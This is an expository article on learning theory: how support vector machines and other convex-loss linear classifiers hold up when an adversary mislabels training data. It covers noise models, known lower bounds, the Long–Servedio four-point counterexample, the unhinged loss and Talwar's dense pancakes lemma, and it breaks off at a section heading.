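# Robustness of support vector machines and other convex-loss classifiers to adversarial label noise

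## Linear classifiers, surrogate losses and models of label noise

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of a weighted sum of their features. A support vector machine is a well-known method for learning those weights from labelled examples. Such a method is robust to adversarial label noise if it still learns nearly the right weights when somebody has deliberately mislabelled part of the training data.

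Spam filtering is a standard example. An email provider collects training labels from users who press a "Report Spam" button, but some of those users are spammers, who report honest newsletters and mark their own mailings as legitimate. *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization* (Talwar, 2020) uses such cases to motivate the goal relevant here, which is to classify honest users' mail correctly, whether or not the filter agrees with the spammers' labels.

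Each message becomes a vector x of d numbers (word counts, the age of the sender's domain and so on), scaled to length about 1. Its label y is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. A linear classifier, or halfspace, has a weight vector w and predicts the sign of w·x. The points with w·x = 0 form a hyperplane perpendicular to w. A rule with an offset, sign(w·x + b), reduces to this form if every input gets one extra constant feature. The product z = y(w·x) is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong, and for a fixed w its absolute value grows with the distance of x from the hyperplane.

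### Counting mistakes, and what replaces the count

The obvious objective to minimize is the number of misclassified training examples, those with z ≤ 0. On clean data this number can be brought to zero. *Noise in Classification* (Balcan and Haghtalab, 2020) formulates the search as a linear program that requires z ≥ 1 on every example, which can be solved in polynomial time. Wrong labels generally make these constraints impossible to satisfy together. The learner then has to choose which examples to misclassify, and the number of possible choices grows exponentially with the number of examples.

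There is almost certainly no efficient general algorithm for finding the halfspace with the fewest mistakes, because the problem is NP-hard, and even approximating the best halfspace is hard. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) shows that, for any constant ε > 0, it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that classifies a 1/2 + ε share of the examples correctly, even when a conjunction such as "contains a link and comes from an unknown sender" agrees with a 1 − ε share. This is nearly the strongest hardness result possible, since always predicting the more common label already gets at least half the examples right. *Hardness Results for Agnostically Learning Low-Degree Polynomial Threshold Functions* (2010) extends the hardness to learners that may output a threshold of a quadratic polynomial, even when some halfspace is almost perfect.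 These are worst-case results, in which the inputs as well as the labels can be chosen adversarially.

Practical methods avoid the count and minimise a convex surrogate loss, which is a convex function of z. Two are standard:

- hinge loss: max(0, 1 − z)
- logistic loss: ln(1 + e^(−z))

An example with z = 2 has a hinge loss of 0 and a logistic loss of 0.13. At z = −3 the losses are 4 and 3.05. A sum of convex functions is convex, so every local minimum is global and a descent method can find it. However, a mistake at z = −3 adds four times as much hinge loss as a mistake at z = 0, even though each counts as one error. The size of each error therefore affects which classifier minimises the surrogate, even when the example's label is false.

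The support vector machine, in the form that Talwar analyses, solves

minimise Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ)) subject to ‖w‖ ≤ 1/γ.

Doubling w doubles every z without changing any prediction, so the loss has no fixed relation to distance unless the length of w is limited. When w has the maximum length 1/γ, an example has z = 1 exactly when it lies at distance γ on the correct side of the hyperplane, and beyond that distance its loss is zero. Most software adds a penalty on ‖w‖² to the loss instead of imposing the constraint. For a suitable penalty weight, the two versions have the same solution.

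### Margin, isotropy and log-concavity

The guarantees for these methods rest on three properties of the clean data, and each has a picture on a line.

If the clean data have margin γ, then projecting them onto the line along w\*, the weight vector of the correct classifier, puts the spam at γ or above and the legitimate mail at −γ or below, with an empty gap of width 2γ. In the notation of the support vector machine, some w\* of length 1/γ achieves y(w\*·x) ≥ 1 on every clean example. The margin does not restrict how the data vary in other directions.

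Data are isotropic when their variance is the same in every direction. If the data are centred at the origin, the variances along d perpendicular axes sum to the average squared length of an input, which is about 1. Each variance is therefore about 1/d, and the standard deviation is about 1/√d, or 0.01 with 10,000 features. Many papers, including Balcan and Haghtalab's, set the variance to 1 instead, which makes a typical input √d long. Dividing distances in those papers by √d converts them to the unit-length scale.

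A density is log-concave if its logarithm is a concave function. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is a parabola, that of a uniform density on an interval is constant there and minus infinity elsewhere, and that of a two-sided exponential density is shaped like a tent. All three are concave. A density with two separate clumps is not log-concave, because its logarithm dips between them. Once a concave function starts to fall, it keeps falling at least as steeply, so the tails of a log-concave density shrink at least exponentially. Projecting a log-concave distribution in d dimensions onto any line also gives a log-concave distribution.

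Balcan and Haghtalab list a further consequence for margins. If the distribution is isotropic and log-concave, the share of points in a thin slab around any hyperplane through the centre is proportional to the slab's thickness, up to constants. The slab is never empty, so two classes separated by such a hyperplane have no margin in the strict sense.

A Gaussian distribution nearly has a margin, however. If the inputs are Gaussian with variance 1/d in each direction, their length is about 1, and for any fixed unit vector w, w·x is Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√d. Half of the points then lie farther than 0.67/√d from the hyperplane w·x = 0, 92% lie farther than 0.1/√d, and about 99% lie farther than 0.01/√d. Because this holds even for a hyperplane that has nothing to do with the labels, Talwar calls a margin of order 1/√d "trivial".

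A margin of C/√d, for a constant C, is only a constant factor larger than the margin most points have by chance, but every clean example must satisfy it. For d = 10,000 and C = 3, the margin is 0.03. Two log-concave distributions, one for each class, can produce such a gap if their centres are several standard deviations apart. A fixed margin of 0.1 is a much stronger assumption in high dimension, because it equals 10 standard deviations when d is 10,000 and 100 when d is a million.

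### Five models of noise

The noise rate η is the fraction of training examples that are corrupted. The effect of a given noise rate depends on who chooses those examples and which parts of them can be changed.

| Model | Who picks the examples | What may change | In the spam filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Chance, with the same probability η everywhere | The label | Users' fingers slip |
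| Bounded (Massart) noise | Chance, with a probability that depends on x but stays at or below η < 1/2 | The label | Users misjudge borderline newsletters more often than lottery scams |
| Adversarial label noise | An adversary who sees the data | The label | Spammers choose which messages to mislabel |
| Malicious noise | Chance, with probability η | Input and label | Spammers write the messages they label |
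| Nasty noise | An adversary who sees the data | Input and label | Spammers can also overwrite honest reports of their choice |

Random noise is mild because it shrinks the differences in error between rules without changing their order. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) shows that if each label is flipped with probability η < 1/2, a rule with clean error e disagrees with the noisy labels at rate η + (1 − 2η)e. At η = 0.2, rules with clean errors of 5% and 10% have noisy errors of 23% and 26%. With enough data, the best rule on the noisy labels is therefore also the best on the clean ones.

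Bounded noise removes the symmetry. The correct classifier is still the most accurate one on the noisy labels, since every label is more likely right than wrong, but it is harder to find. According to the summary in *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (2026), efficient algorithms reach an error of η + ε for arbitrary input distributions. That can be far above the best achievable error if most inputs are much less noisy than the bound allows. Talwar treats bounded noise as a special case of adversarial label noise, because an adversary with a budget of η can flip the same labels that random noise would.

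Adversarial label noise is harmful mainly because the adversary chooses which examples to corrupt. Diochnos describes a weaker adversary who can decide whether to flip a label, but only on randomly selected examples. Against that adversary, minimising mistakes over a finite class of rules needs no more data than it does under random noise. An adversary who chooses the examples can concentrate the flips in one region. In Diochnos's example, the rules are functions that depend only on how many of the input's bits are 1, and flipping slightly more than ε/2 of the labels is enough to force a clean error of at least ε. The adversary selects a region that holds just over an ε share of the inputs and flips a bare majority of the labels there and none elsewhere. Flipping 10% of the labels can therefore cause an error of nearly 20%.

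Under malicious and nasty noise, the adversary can choose the inputs as well as the labels of the examples it corrupts. Nasty noise is at least as hard by definition, because the adversary sees the whole sample before choosing which examples to replace. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the two models are essentially equivalent for learners that must work for every input distribution. For a fixed distribution, under a standard cryptographic assumption, the noise rates that efficient learners can tolerate in the two models may differ by an arbitrarily large factor.

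Malicious noise and adversarial label noise are an exception to the ordering of noise models by strength, since neither is strictly stronger than the other. A malicious adversary can forge inputs but only in examples selected by chance, while a label adversary chooses which examples to corrupt but can change only their labels. Nasty noise includes both models. Malicious noise conventionally ranks above adversarial label noise because forged inputs do more harm to the usual algorithms, including convex minimisation.

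### Two goals that are easy to confuse

Some results bound the clean error, which is the learned rule's error rate on uncorrupted examples from the original distribution. Others bound the error measured against the noisy labels, by OPT + ε or by C·OPT + ε for some constant C, where OPT is the lowest error that any linear classifier achieves on those noisy labels.

The second goal makes sense when the labels are correct and the "noise" is the model's failure to fit them. If no hyperplane separates spam from legitimate mail, the examples that are hard to fit are still part of the task, and a filter should classify as many of them correctly as it can. When the labels are false, fitting them has no value, and clean error is the right measure.

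Converting a guarantee on noisy error into one on clean error, or the reverse, weakens it. Suppose an adversary has flipped 10% of the labels and OPT is 10%, which the correct classifier attains. A learned rule with a noisy error of 20% is within a factor of two of OPT, but its clean error may be anywhere from 10% to 30%, because flipping a tenth of the labels can change a rule's measured error by up to ten points either way. Even a rule that matches OPT exactly is guaranteed only to have a clean error below about 20%. Conversion in the other direction loses little, since a clean error of 0.1% means a noisy error of at most 10.1%.

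*Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals* (Zheng, 2026), one of the strongest recent results, gives a polynomial-time algorithm with error at most C·OPT + ε for every halfspace, wherever its hyperplane lies, under any full-dimensional log-concave input distribution. The algorithm needs no margin and tolerates arbitrary labels. But a bound of this form alone cannot guarantee a clean error far below the noise rate.

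### The Kearns and Li limit

Without assumptions on the data, no method can get its error below the noise rate. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved this for malicious noise, and Diochnos gives a version of the argument that needs only two inputs.

Suppose two candidate classifiers agree on u and disagree on v, and one of them is correct. Clean data consist of u with probability 1 − ε and v with probability ε. Whenever the malicious adversary gets a turn, which happens with probability η, the adversary submits v with the wrong label. The learner then receives v with its true label at rate (1 − η)ε and with the false one at rate η. The two rates are equal when

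ε = η/(1 − η).

The training data then look the same whichever candidate is correct, so more data cannot help. Any fixed label for v is wrong in one of the two cases and gives a clean error of η/(1 − η), which is 11.1% for η = 0.10. Blanc and colleagues give the corresponding lower bound for nasty noise as 2η. Both bounds are for deterministic rules; a rule that labels v at random can do somewhat better on average.

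The obstacle remains even when the margin is large. Let u and v be orthogonal unit vectors. In the basis (u, v), the weight vectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 agree on u and disagree on v, and each has a margin of 0.71, which is very large for high-dimensional data. The adversary can exploit this by flipping labels alone, without forging examples. Suppose v makes up 20% of the clean data and the adversary flips half of its labels, using a budget of 10%. The learner again sees v with both labels equally often, and now risks a clean error of 20%.

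The construction depends on an input distribution with all its mass at two points, which is not log-concave. But log-concave data split by a hyperplane have no margin, and an adversary can use all its label flips on the points closest to the boundary. In Talwar's theorem, flipping a constant fraction of the labels does almost no harm, but the theorem assumes both a margin of order 1/√d and log-concave classes. How much of this protection comes from the margin alone, how much from log-concavity alone, and how much requires both?

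## Why a margin alone does not protect a convex minimiser

The gradient of a single example's loss shows how that example affects a convex minimiser. For a loss φ and z = y(w·x), the downhill direction is

−φ′(z) · y x.

An example with margin z pulls the weight vector towards x if its label is +1 and away from x if its label is −1, with strength −φ′(z). For the hinge loss, this strength is 1 when z < 1 and 0 when z > 1. For the logistic loss, it is 1/(1 + e^z), which is 0.12 at z = 2, 0.5 at z = 0 and 0.95 at z = −3. The slope of a convex function never decreases from left to right, so the pull never weakens as z falls. An example with a false label deep inside the other class therefore keeps its full pull, however implausible the label.

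The length of the input matters as well. Suppose γ = 0.01, and let w\* be the direction of the correct classifier. Under the hinge loss, a correctly labelled example at distance γ from the hyperplane pulls towards w\* with a strength of at most 0.01. A mislabelled example at distance 1 pulls the opposite way with a strength of 1, so it takes at least 100 of these correctly labelled examples to offset it. The margin sets a minimum distance for every clean example, but the adversary can mislabel the most distant ones. The ratio between the two distances, 1/γ, reappears in most of the bounds below.

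### Long and Servedio's four points

Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, constructed a very small data set that exploits this imbalance. They studied boosting, a family of methods that combine many simple rules into a weighted vote and choose the weights by reducing a convex loss. Such a vote is a linear classifier whose features are the rules' outputs, so the result also applies to logistic regression.

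All the points lie in the plane and have the true label +1. One "large margin" point is at (1, 0), one "puller" is at (γ, 5γ), and two "penalisers" are both at (γ, −γ). The weight vector (1, 0) classifies all of them correctly with margin γ, and no other direction has a larger margin.

Let γ = 0.01, and let chance flip each label with probability η = 0.1. At a point with score s = w·x, the average logistic loss is then

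0.9 ln(1 + e^(−s)) + 0.1 ln(1 + e^s),

and its derivative is σ(s) − 0.9, where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The loss is lowest at s = ln 9 = 2.20, so that is the ideal score for every point. A weight vector (w₁, w₂) gives the large-margin point a score of w₁, the puller q = 0.01(w₁ + 5w₂) and the penalisers p = 0.01(w₁ − w₂). Raising both p and q to 2.20 would take w = (220, 0), and then each false label at (1, 0) would cost a loss of 220.

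It is much cheaper to keep w₁ near 2.2 and reduce the loss on the other points through w₂, which has no effect at (1, 0). The puller has a second coordinate of 5γ, while the two penalisers have −γ each, so the puller wins and w₂ grows. Setting both partial derivatives to zero gives

(σ(w₁) − 0.9) + 0.01 [2(σ(p) − 0.9) + (σ(q) − 0.9)] = 0,

5(σ(q) − 0.9) = 2(σ(p) − 0.9).

The solution is w = (2.32, 18.78), which points 83 degrees away from the correct direction. Both penalisers end up on the wrong side:

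| Point | Copies | Score under (100, 0) | Score at the logistic minimiser (2.32, 18.78) | Score at the hinge minimiser (1, 19.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large margin, (1, 0) | 1 | 100 | 2.32 | 1 |
| Puller, (0.01, 0.05) | 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Penaliser, (0.01, −0.01) | 2 | 1 | −0.16 | −0.19 |

The clean error is 50%, even though a perfect linear classifier exists and 90% of the labels are correct. More data would not help, because these are the exact minimisers for the noisy distribution. The logistic minimiser has an average loss of 0.568, while every vector that classifies all four points correctly has an average loss of at least about 0.588.

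The hinge loss does no better. Its minimiser has length 19.8, well within the support vector machine's limit of 1/γ = 100. The minimiser's average hinge loss is 0.68, whereas the correct vector (100, 0) has an average hinge loss of 2.68, almost all of it from false labels at (1, 0).

For the hinge loss with γ = 0.01, the failure begins at a noise rate of about 2.3%. The puller's score stays at 1 along the line from (1, 19.8) to (100, 0). Along this line, each unit increase in w₁ adds η to the loss at the large-margin point and subtracts 2.4γ(1 − 2η) from the total loss at the two penalisers. The wrong vector, (1, 19.8), therefore has the lower loss when η > 2.4γ(1 − 2η). At 2% noise, the minimiser is (100, 0), which makes no mistakes.

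An adversary can do the same damage as random noise with fewer flips, because it can put them all at the large-margin point. Flipping slightly more than 2.4% of the labels there, or 0.6% of all labels, produces the same hinge minimiser and clean error of 50%.

The failure does not depend on the puller and the penalisers being short. We can give every point a third coordinate that brings its length to 1, positive in half of its copies and negative in the other half. By symmetry, a convex loss is lowest with no weight on this coordinate, so the minimiser makes the same mistakes as before. An offset does not help in general either. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, note that an offset makes the original example trivial, since the learner can classify every point as positive. Adding the mirror image −x of each point, with the label −1, rules out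 this solution and leaves the minimiser unchanged.

### How general the failure is

Long and Servedio proved that the construction works for every noise rate between 0 and 1/2 and every smooth, non-increasing convex loss that slopes downwards at zero and tends to zero for large z. For each combination of noise rate and loss, some γ below 1/6 makes the minimiser misclassify both penalisers. The proof takes a weight vector tilted just past 45 degrees, the smallest tilt that misclassifies the penalisers, and uses continuity to find a γ at which the gradient at that vector is zero. The margin therefore depends on the noise rate. The theorem does not settle whether a learner with a given margin can tolerate some smaller amount of noise, as the hinge loss does in the example when the noise rate is below 2.3%.

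Stopping the optimisation early does not solve the problem. Long and Servedio rotate the data so that the bad minimiser lies on a coordinate axis, and boosting, which changes one weight at a time, reaches it in the first step. They also show that a fixed limit on the sum of the absolute weights can fail, using two other points, (2γ, −γ) and (−γ, 2γ), with slightly more data at the first. When γ is tiny, all scores stay near zero, where the loss is almost linear, so the learner puts all its weight on the first feature and misclassifies the second point. The same argument holds with clean labels, so this part of the result provides little information about noise.

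The construction also has a version with 21 features, each equal to ±1, in which a majority vote of the features is always right. Long and Servedio generated 100 such data sets of 4,000 examples, flipped 10% of the labels and ran three boosting methods for 100 rounds. The average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, which uses the exponential loss e^(−z), 30% for LogitBoost, which uses the logistic loss, and 27% for MadaBoost, whose loss grows only linearly for negative z.

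*Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund, 2014) tested similar data and measured error against the true labels. With 1,600 training examples and 10% noise, AdaBoost had an error of 23% and a logistic version 22%. BrownBoost and RobustBoost, which use non-convex losses, had errors of 0% and 1%. Both methods reduce the weight of examples that stay badly misclassified, but they need a target error rate. When the target was 8% and the true noise rate was 10%, both had an error of 40%. The errors of 0% and 1% were achieved with a heuristic that raises the target during training.

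When Cheamanunkul and colleagues widened the margin in the same experiments, the errors at 10% noise fell to 2% for AdaBoost and 0% for the logistic version. At 30% noise, the errors were still 12% and 11%, compared with 4% and 3% for the non-convex methods.

### What a margin does guarantee

Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, worked out how the worst case depends on the margin. They begin with an example on a line that has almost no margin. A share 1 − ν of the data lies at M and −M, close to zero, with correct labels. The remaining share ν lies at 1 and −1, with every label wrong. A classifier on the line has a single weight w, and at w = 0 the slope of the average loss is

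φ′(0) [(1 − ν)M − ν].

Since φ′(0) is negative, the slope is positive whenever M < ν/(1 − ν), and the minimiser then has a negative weight. With M = 0.05 and ν = 5%, the distant 5% of the data reverses the classifier, and the clean error is 100%. The calculation uses only the slope of the loss at zero, so it applies to the hinge, logistic and exponential losses.

If the margin is large enough relative to the noise, the hinge loss does come with a guarantee. Let ν now be the margin error of the best classifier, meaning the share of training examples that are on the wrong side of its hyperplane or within γ of it. In the scaling of the support vector machine, these are the examples with z < 1. All the others have zero hinge loss. Because inputs have length at most 1 and the weight vector has length at most 1/γ, no z is below −1/γ, and no loss exceeds 1 + 1/γ. The best classifier's average hinge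 loss is therefore at most ν(1 + 1/γ). The minimiser's average loss is no higher, and each of its mistakes costs at least 1, so

error of the hinge minimiser ≤ (1 + 1/γ) ν.

The bound applies to the error on the noisy labels. When an adversary flips a fraction η of the labels on data with margin γ, ν is at most η, and the clean error can exceed the bound by at most η. In the four-point example, flipping 0.6% of the labels with γ = 0.01 gives a bound of 61%, and the noisy error is about 51%.

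No other convex loss can improve on the hinge loss's bound by more than a factor of two. Ben-David and colleagues show that for each convex loss there are data on which the minimiser has an error of at least ν(1 + 1/γ)/2, or 1/2 if that is smaller. With γ = 0.1 and ν = 1%, minimising the hinge loss guarantees an error of at most 11%, while minimising any convex loss gives an error of at least 5.5% on some data.

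Some losses are much worse than this. The lower bound for the squared hinge loss grows with 1/γ², and the one for the exponential loss grows exponentially in 1/γ. With a margin of 0.1 and a margin error of 0.01%, the hinge minimiser misclassifies at most 0.11% of the data, while the exponential-loss minimiser can misclassify 12.5%. The logistic loss grows linearly for negative z, and its lower bound behaves like that of the hinge loss when the margin is small.

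These bounds are weak for high-dimensional data. When d is 10,000, a margin of 3/√d is 0.03, so the bounds allow a noisy error of 34% with only 1% of the labels flipped. To keep the bound below a target ε, the noise rate must be below roughly εγ, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√d at this margin. Talwar's theorem allows a constant noise rate at a margin of the same order, so the protection it guarantees cannot come from the margin alone.

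### The limit of order εγ under malicious noise

When the adversary can forge inputs, convex minimisers can also tolerate noise only at rates on the order of εγ. In *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise*, Long and Servedio fix the margin γ and ask how much malicious noise a learner can tolerate. They show that at a noise rate of 16εγ, for any ε and γ up to 1/8, minimising a convex surrogate almost always fails to reach a clean error of ε.

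When the learner has enough data to succeed without noise, the counterexample needs only two clean inputs, both positive. A fraction 1 − 2ε of the clean data lies at (0, 1), and the remaining 2ε lies at a point on the first axis, about γ from the origin. The adversary labels all its examples negative and places half of them at (1, 0) and half at (0, 1). Its negative examples at (0, 1) only ensure that the loss has a minimum.

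When the first weight is zero, the rare clean point pulls it up in proportion to 2εγ, and the forgeries at (1, 0) pull it down in proportion to η/2. For ε = 5% and γ = 0.01, the noise rate η = 16εγ is 0.8%, and the forgeries pull about four times as hard as the clean data. The first weight therefore stays at zero or becomes negative, and the classifier gets the rare point wrong, for a clean error of 10%. A standard penalty on each weight does not change this, because it is flat at zero.

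The hinge loss reaches this limit up to a constant, since the argument for the upper bound of Ben-David and colleagues does not assume that the corrupted inputs are genuine. The Perceptron, which corrects its weights after each mistake, also tolerates noise of order εγ. Long and Servedio give an efficient non-convex algorithm that raises the tolerance to order εγ√log(1/γ). For γ = 0.01 the additional factor is about 2, before constants. The algorithm repeatedly draws about log(1/γ) random halfspaces, takes their majority vote, and combines the best votes with a boosting method that limits the weight of any one example. Kearns and Li's limit is close to ε, so a large gap remains between what these algorithms tolerate and what might be possible with unlimited computing time.

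### Is convexity to blame?

Many papers that cite the four-point result treat it as a verdict on convex losses. Van Rooyen and colleagues answered with a convex loss that random label noise does not affect. Their "unhinged" loss is 1 − z, the hinge loss without the cut-off at zero. If chance flips labels at rate η, the expected loss is

(1 − η)(1 − z) + η(1 + z) = 1 − (1 − 2η)z,

so noise only rescales the part that depends on the classifier. A correctly classified example far from the hyperplane now earns a large negative loss, which offsets the large positive loss of a mislabelled example in the same place. Long and Servedio's theorem does not apply because it assumes a loss that never goes below zero. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that, up to scaling and added constants, the unhinged loss is the only convex loss with a strong form of this robustness, in which noise never changes how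 the loss ranks any two classifiers.

Because the unhinged loss has no lower bound, the learner must limit the length of w. The minimiser then points along the average of yx over the training data. For the four points with γ = 0.01, this direction is proportional to (1.03, 0.03) and classifies all four correctly. An adversary would have to flip about 12.5% of all labels to change that, compared with 0.6% for the hinge loss. In tests on samples of 800 from a Long–Servedio distribution, van Rooyen and colleagues found that the hinge loss gave an average error of 15% at 10% noise and 42% at 40% noise, while the unhinged loss gave zero error at both rates.

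A strongly regularised support vector machine gives the same classifier. If w and the inputs all have length at most 1, z never exceeds 1, so the hinge loss stays linear in z. On the four points, the support vector machine succeeds when the length of w is limited to 1 but fails when the limit is 100.

However, robustness to noise is useful only if the classifier is accurate without noise. Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, replied with a separable, noise-free data set on which the unhinged loss fails. All labels are positive. A quarter of the data lies at (1, 0), a quarter at (γ, √(1 − γ²)) and half at (γ, −2γ), with γ below 0.0901. For γ = 0.05 the average is (0.29, 0.20), which gives the third point a negative score, so the error is 50%. Minimising the hinge loss on the same data, with the usual limit of 1/γ on the length of w, would classify every point correctly.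 Long and Servedio note that the unhinged loss does reasonably well on natural data. It is closely related to a classifier that models each class as a spherical Gaussian, and it works when most of the information is in the class averages.

*Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (Mazuelas and Álvarez, 2025) proposes a compromise that also maximises the average of z, with a penalty on the weights, but requires every score to lie between −1/2 and 1/2 so that distant points cannot dominate. Its guarantee covers labels flipped by an adversary. Relative to training on unlimited clean data, the noise adds at most twice the noise rate times the distance between the two weight vectors (the sum of absolute differences). The bound is therefore informative only when noise does not move the weights far.

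A different defence of convex losses attributes the failure to the linear classifier. Reid and Williamson (2010), in *Composite Binary Losses*, had concluded that no convex "proper" loss, meaning one that the true label probabilities minimise, is robust to label noise. But at 10% noise, the true probability of a positive label is 90% at each of the four points, so a learner that found these probabilities would classify all four correctly. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, examine this apparent paradox and find that linear classifiers still fail under proper losses that treat the two labels asymmetrically. Their boosting algorithm, which can use the same convex losses to build decision trees and other richer models, learns the correct probabilities on the four points at any noise rate below one half.

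With the numbers above, the ideal logistic score is 2.20 at every point. A decision tree can assign that score to all of them, but a linear classifier cannot, because it has only two weights for three distinct inputs. In the 2022 paper, Mansour and colleagues caution against blaming the model alone, and point to how each part of a learning system is parameterised. Their later version, *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2023), says more bluntly that neither losses nor algorithms are to blame.

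There is little disagreement about the mathematics. Long and Servedio had already written in 2009 that their argument relies on the restriction to linear classifiers, and that some boosting methods with richer models tolerate random noise. The failure requires a convex loss that penalises large errors heavily, a linear model, and clean points at very different distances from the hyperplane. Changing any one of these conditions can remove the failure. The linear class contains a perfect classifier for the four points, so it is too limited only in the sense that none of its classifiers gives all four the score that the loss favours.

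Using a richer model also helps only if the noise is random, so that most labels at each input are still correct. An adversary can flip most of the labels at one input, and a richer model that estimates the label probabilities accurately will then learn the false label. Replacing the linear classifier with a decision tree therefore does not solve the problem of adversarial label noise in general.

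### Other algorithms that need only a margin

Under bounded noise, a margin is enough for some efficient algorithms, although they guarantee only an error of η + ε on the noisy labels. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos found the first in 2019. According to *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Zarifis, 2025), it divides the input space into regions and uses a different linear classifier in each. A 2020 algorithm returns a single halfspace but needs about 1/(γ⁴ε³) examples. Diakonikolas and Zarifis reduced this to about 1/(γ²ε²), and Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues independently did the same in *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (2025). Both methods divide each example's influence by its distance from the current hyperplane, with a safeguard of order γ against dividing by nearly zero. This removes the advantage that distant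 points have under a fixed convex loss. Diakonikolas and Zarifis still use convex losses, but reweight them at every step. On the four points at 10% noise, misclassifying one raises the noisy error to at least 30%, so either algorithm must classify all four correctly once ε is below 0.2. Both papers cite strong evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can beat η + ε in general, so the clean error may remain about as large as η even when most inputs have little noise.

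## How correctly labelled points outweigh mislabelled ones at the optimum

Descent on a convex loss ends where the gradients from all the training examples cancel, unless the limit on the length of w stops it first. In the four-point data set, a few distant mislabelled points were enough to cancel the gradients from many correctly labelled ones.

Talwar gives conditions under which the minimiser classifies most clean examples correctly. Most clean examples must have many other clean examples close to them, in a weak sense of "close", and the combined pull of the corrupted examples must not be large. If a classifier misclassifies a clean example that has many such neighbours, it also gets the neighbours wrong, or only barely right. The neighbours then all pull towards the correct rule, and the corrupted examples' pull is too small to cancel theirs, so the classifier cannot be the minimiser.

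The proof needs two numbers for each training example. Let ŵ be the minimiser, u the unit vector in its direction, and u\* the unit vector of the correct classifier. For example i, define

pᵢ = yᵢ(u·xᵢ) and mᵢ = yᵢ(u\*·xᵢ).

These are the example's signed distances from the learned and the correct hyperplane, positive when the example lies on the side that matches its label. Every clean example has mᵢ ≥ γ. Of the n training examples, ηn are corrupted.

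### Pancakes

Take any unit vector w and mark each clean example on a line at the position y(w·x). Multiplying by the label folds the two classes together, so a spam message at 0.2 and a legitimate one at −0.2 both land at 0.2. The pancake of an example (x, y) consists of all examples (x′, y′) that land within τ of it:

|y′(w·x′) − y(w·x)| ≤ τ.

After the folding, a pancake is a slab 2τ thick in the direction w and unbounded in the other d − 1 directions. Two messages can share a pancake even if they have opposite labels and no words in common. A pancake is ρ-dense if it contains at least a fraction ρ of the clean data.

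For a small picture, suppose that ten clean examples land at

−0.02, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.14, 0.15, 0.17, 0.18, 0.20 and 0.45,

and let τ = 0.05. The pancake of the example at 0.14 runs from 0.09 to 0.19 and holds seven of the ten. The one at 0.20 has a pancake with four examples in it. The examples at −0.02 and 0.45 are alone in theirs. With ρ = 0.4, eight of the ten examples have dense pancakes.

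The dense pancakes condition with parameters (τ, ρ, β) requires that in every direction w, all but a fraction β of clean examples have a ρ-dense pancake. The isolated examples may differ between directions. The picture shows one direction in which the requirement holds with τ = 0.05, ρ = 0.4 and β = 0.2. Isotropic log-concave classes meet the condition with τ of order log(1/β)/√d.

The condition covers every direction because nobody knows in advance how the corrupted data will move the minimiser. The proof uses only the pancakes in the learned direction u, and Talwar suggests that a practitioner could check those on a clean validation set. A conference reviewer of the paper noted that this requires knowing which validation examples are clean.

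### The linear sum norm

A corrupted example pulls the weight vector in the direction yᵢxᵢ, with a strength between 0 and 1 under the hinge loss. The strengths depend on ŵ, which is unknown before training, so the proof allows for the worst combination. The linear sum norm of the corrupted set O is

S(O) = max ‖Σ aᵢ yᵢ xᵢ‖, where the sum runs over O and each weight aᵢ lies between 0 and 1.

Each corrupted example can be drawn as an arrow yᵢxᵢ of length at most 1, which may be shortened but not lengthened or reversed. S(O) is then the greatest distance from the origin that the arrows can reach when laid end to end. For 100 arrows of length 1, it depends heavily on how they are arranged:

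| Arrangement of 100 unit arrows | Linear sum norm |
|---|---|
| All in the same direction | 100 |
| Half in one direction, half in the opposite one | 50 |
| Spread evenly around a circle | about 32 |
| All perpendicular to one another | 10 |

In the second row, the longest sum leaves out one of the two halves. The length of a sum is a convex function of the weights, so the greatest length can always be reached by using each arrow whole or leaving it out, without partly shortening any. It is therefore enough to look for the subset of corrupted examples with the longest sum. Talwar calls the length of that sum the hereditary sum norm.

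Talwar's printed definition of the linear sum norm omits the labels yᵢ, but the proof needs them. A false positive at x and a false negative at −x both pull towards x, and their combined pull is twice the length of x. Without the labels, the weighted sum of the two inputs can be no longer than x. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Shen, 2025) allows weights from −1 to 1, which makes the labels irrelevant and at most doubles the norm.

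### The dense pancakes lemma

Let the clean training examples have margin γ, and let ŵ minimise the total hinge loss subject to ‖ŵ‖ ≤ 1/γ. Take any clean example (x, y) with margin γ, whether or not it belongs to the training sample. Suppose that its pancake in the direction u, with τ ≤ γ/2, holds at least a fraction ρ of the clean training examples. If

(1 − η)ρn · √(γ² − τ²) > S(O),

then ŵ classifies (x, y) correctly.

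The factor (1 − η)ρn is a lower bound on the number of clean training examples in the pancake. The square root, which is 0.87γ when τ = γ/2, is the least that each of them contributes in the relevant direction. The condition therefore compares the smallest possible total contribution of these clean examples with the largest possible total contribution of the corrupted ones.

If the dense pancakes condition holds between the clean training sample and the clean distribution, the lemma applies to all but a fraction β of new examples, so the clean error is at most β. This bound does not contain the noise rate, and noise affects only whether the inequality holds.

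An adversary who chooses which labels to flip can also reduce the number of correctly labelled points in a pancake. If the pancake contained a fraction ρ₀ of the whole sample before the attack, at least (ρ₀ − η)n of its points keep their correct labels, and this number replaces (1 − η)ρn.

### When the norm limit does not bind

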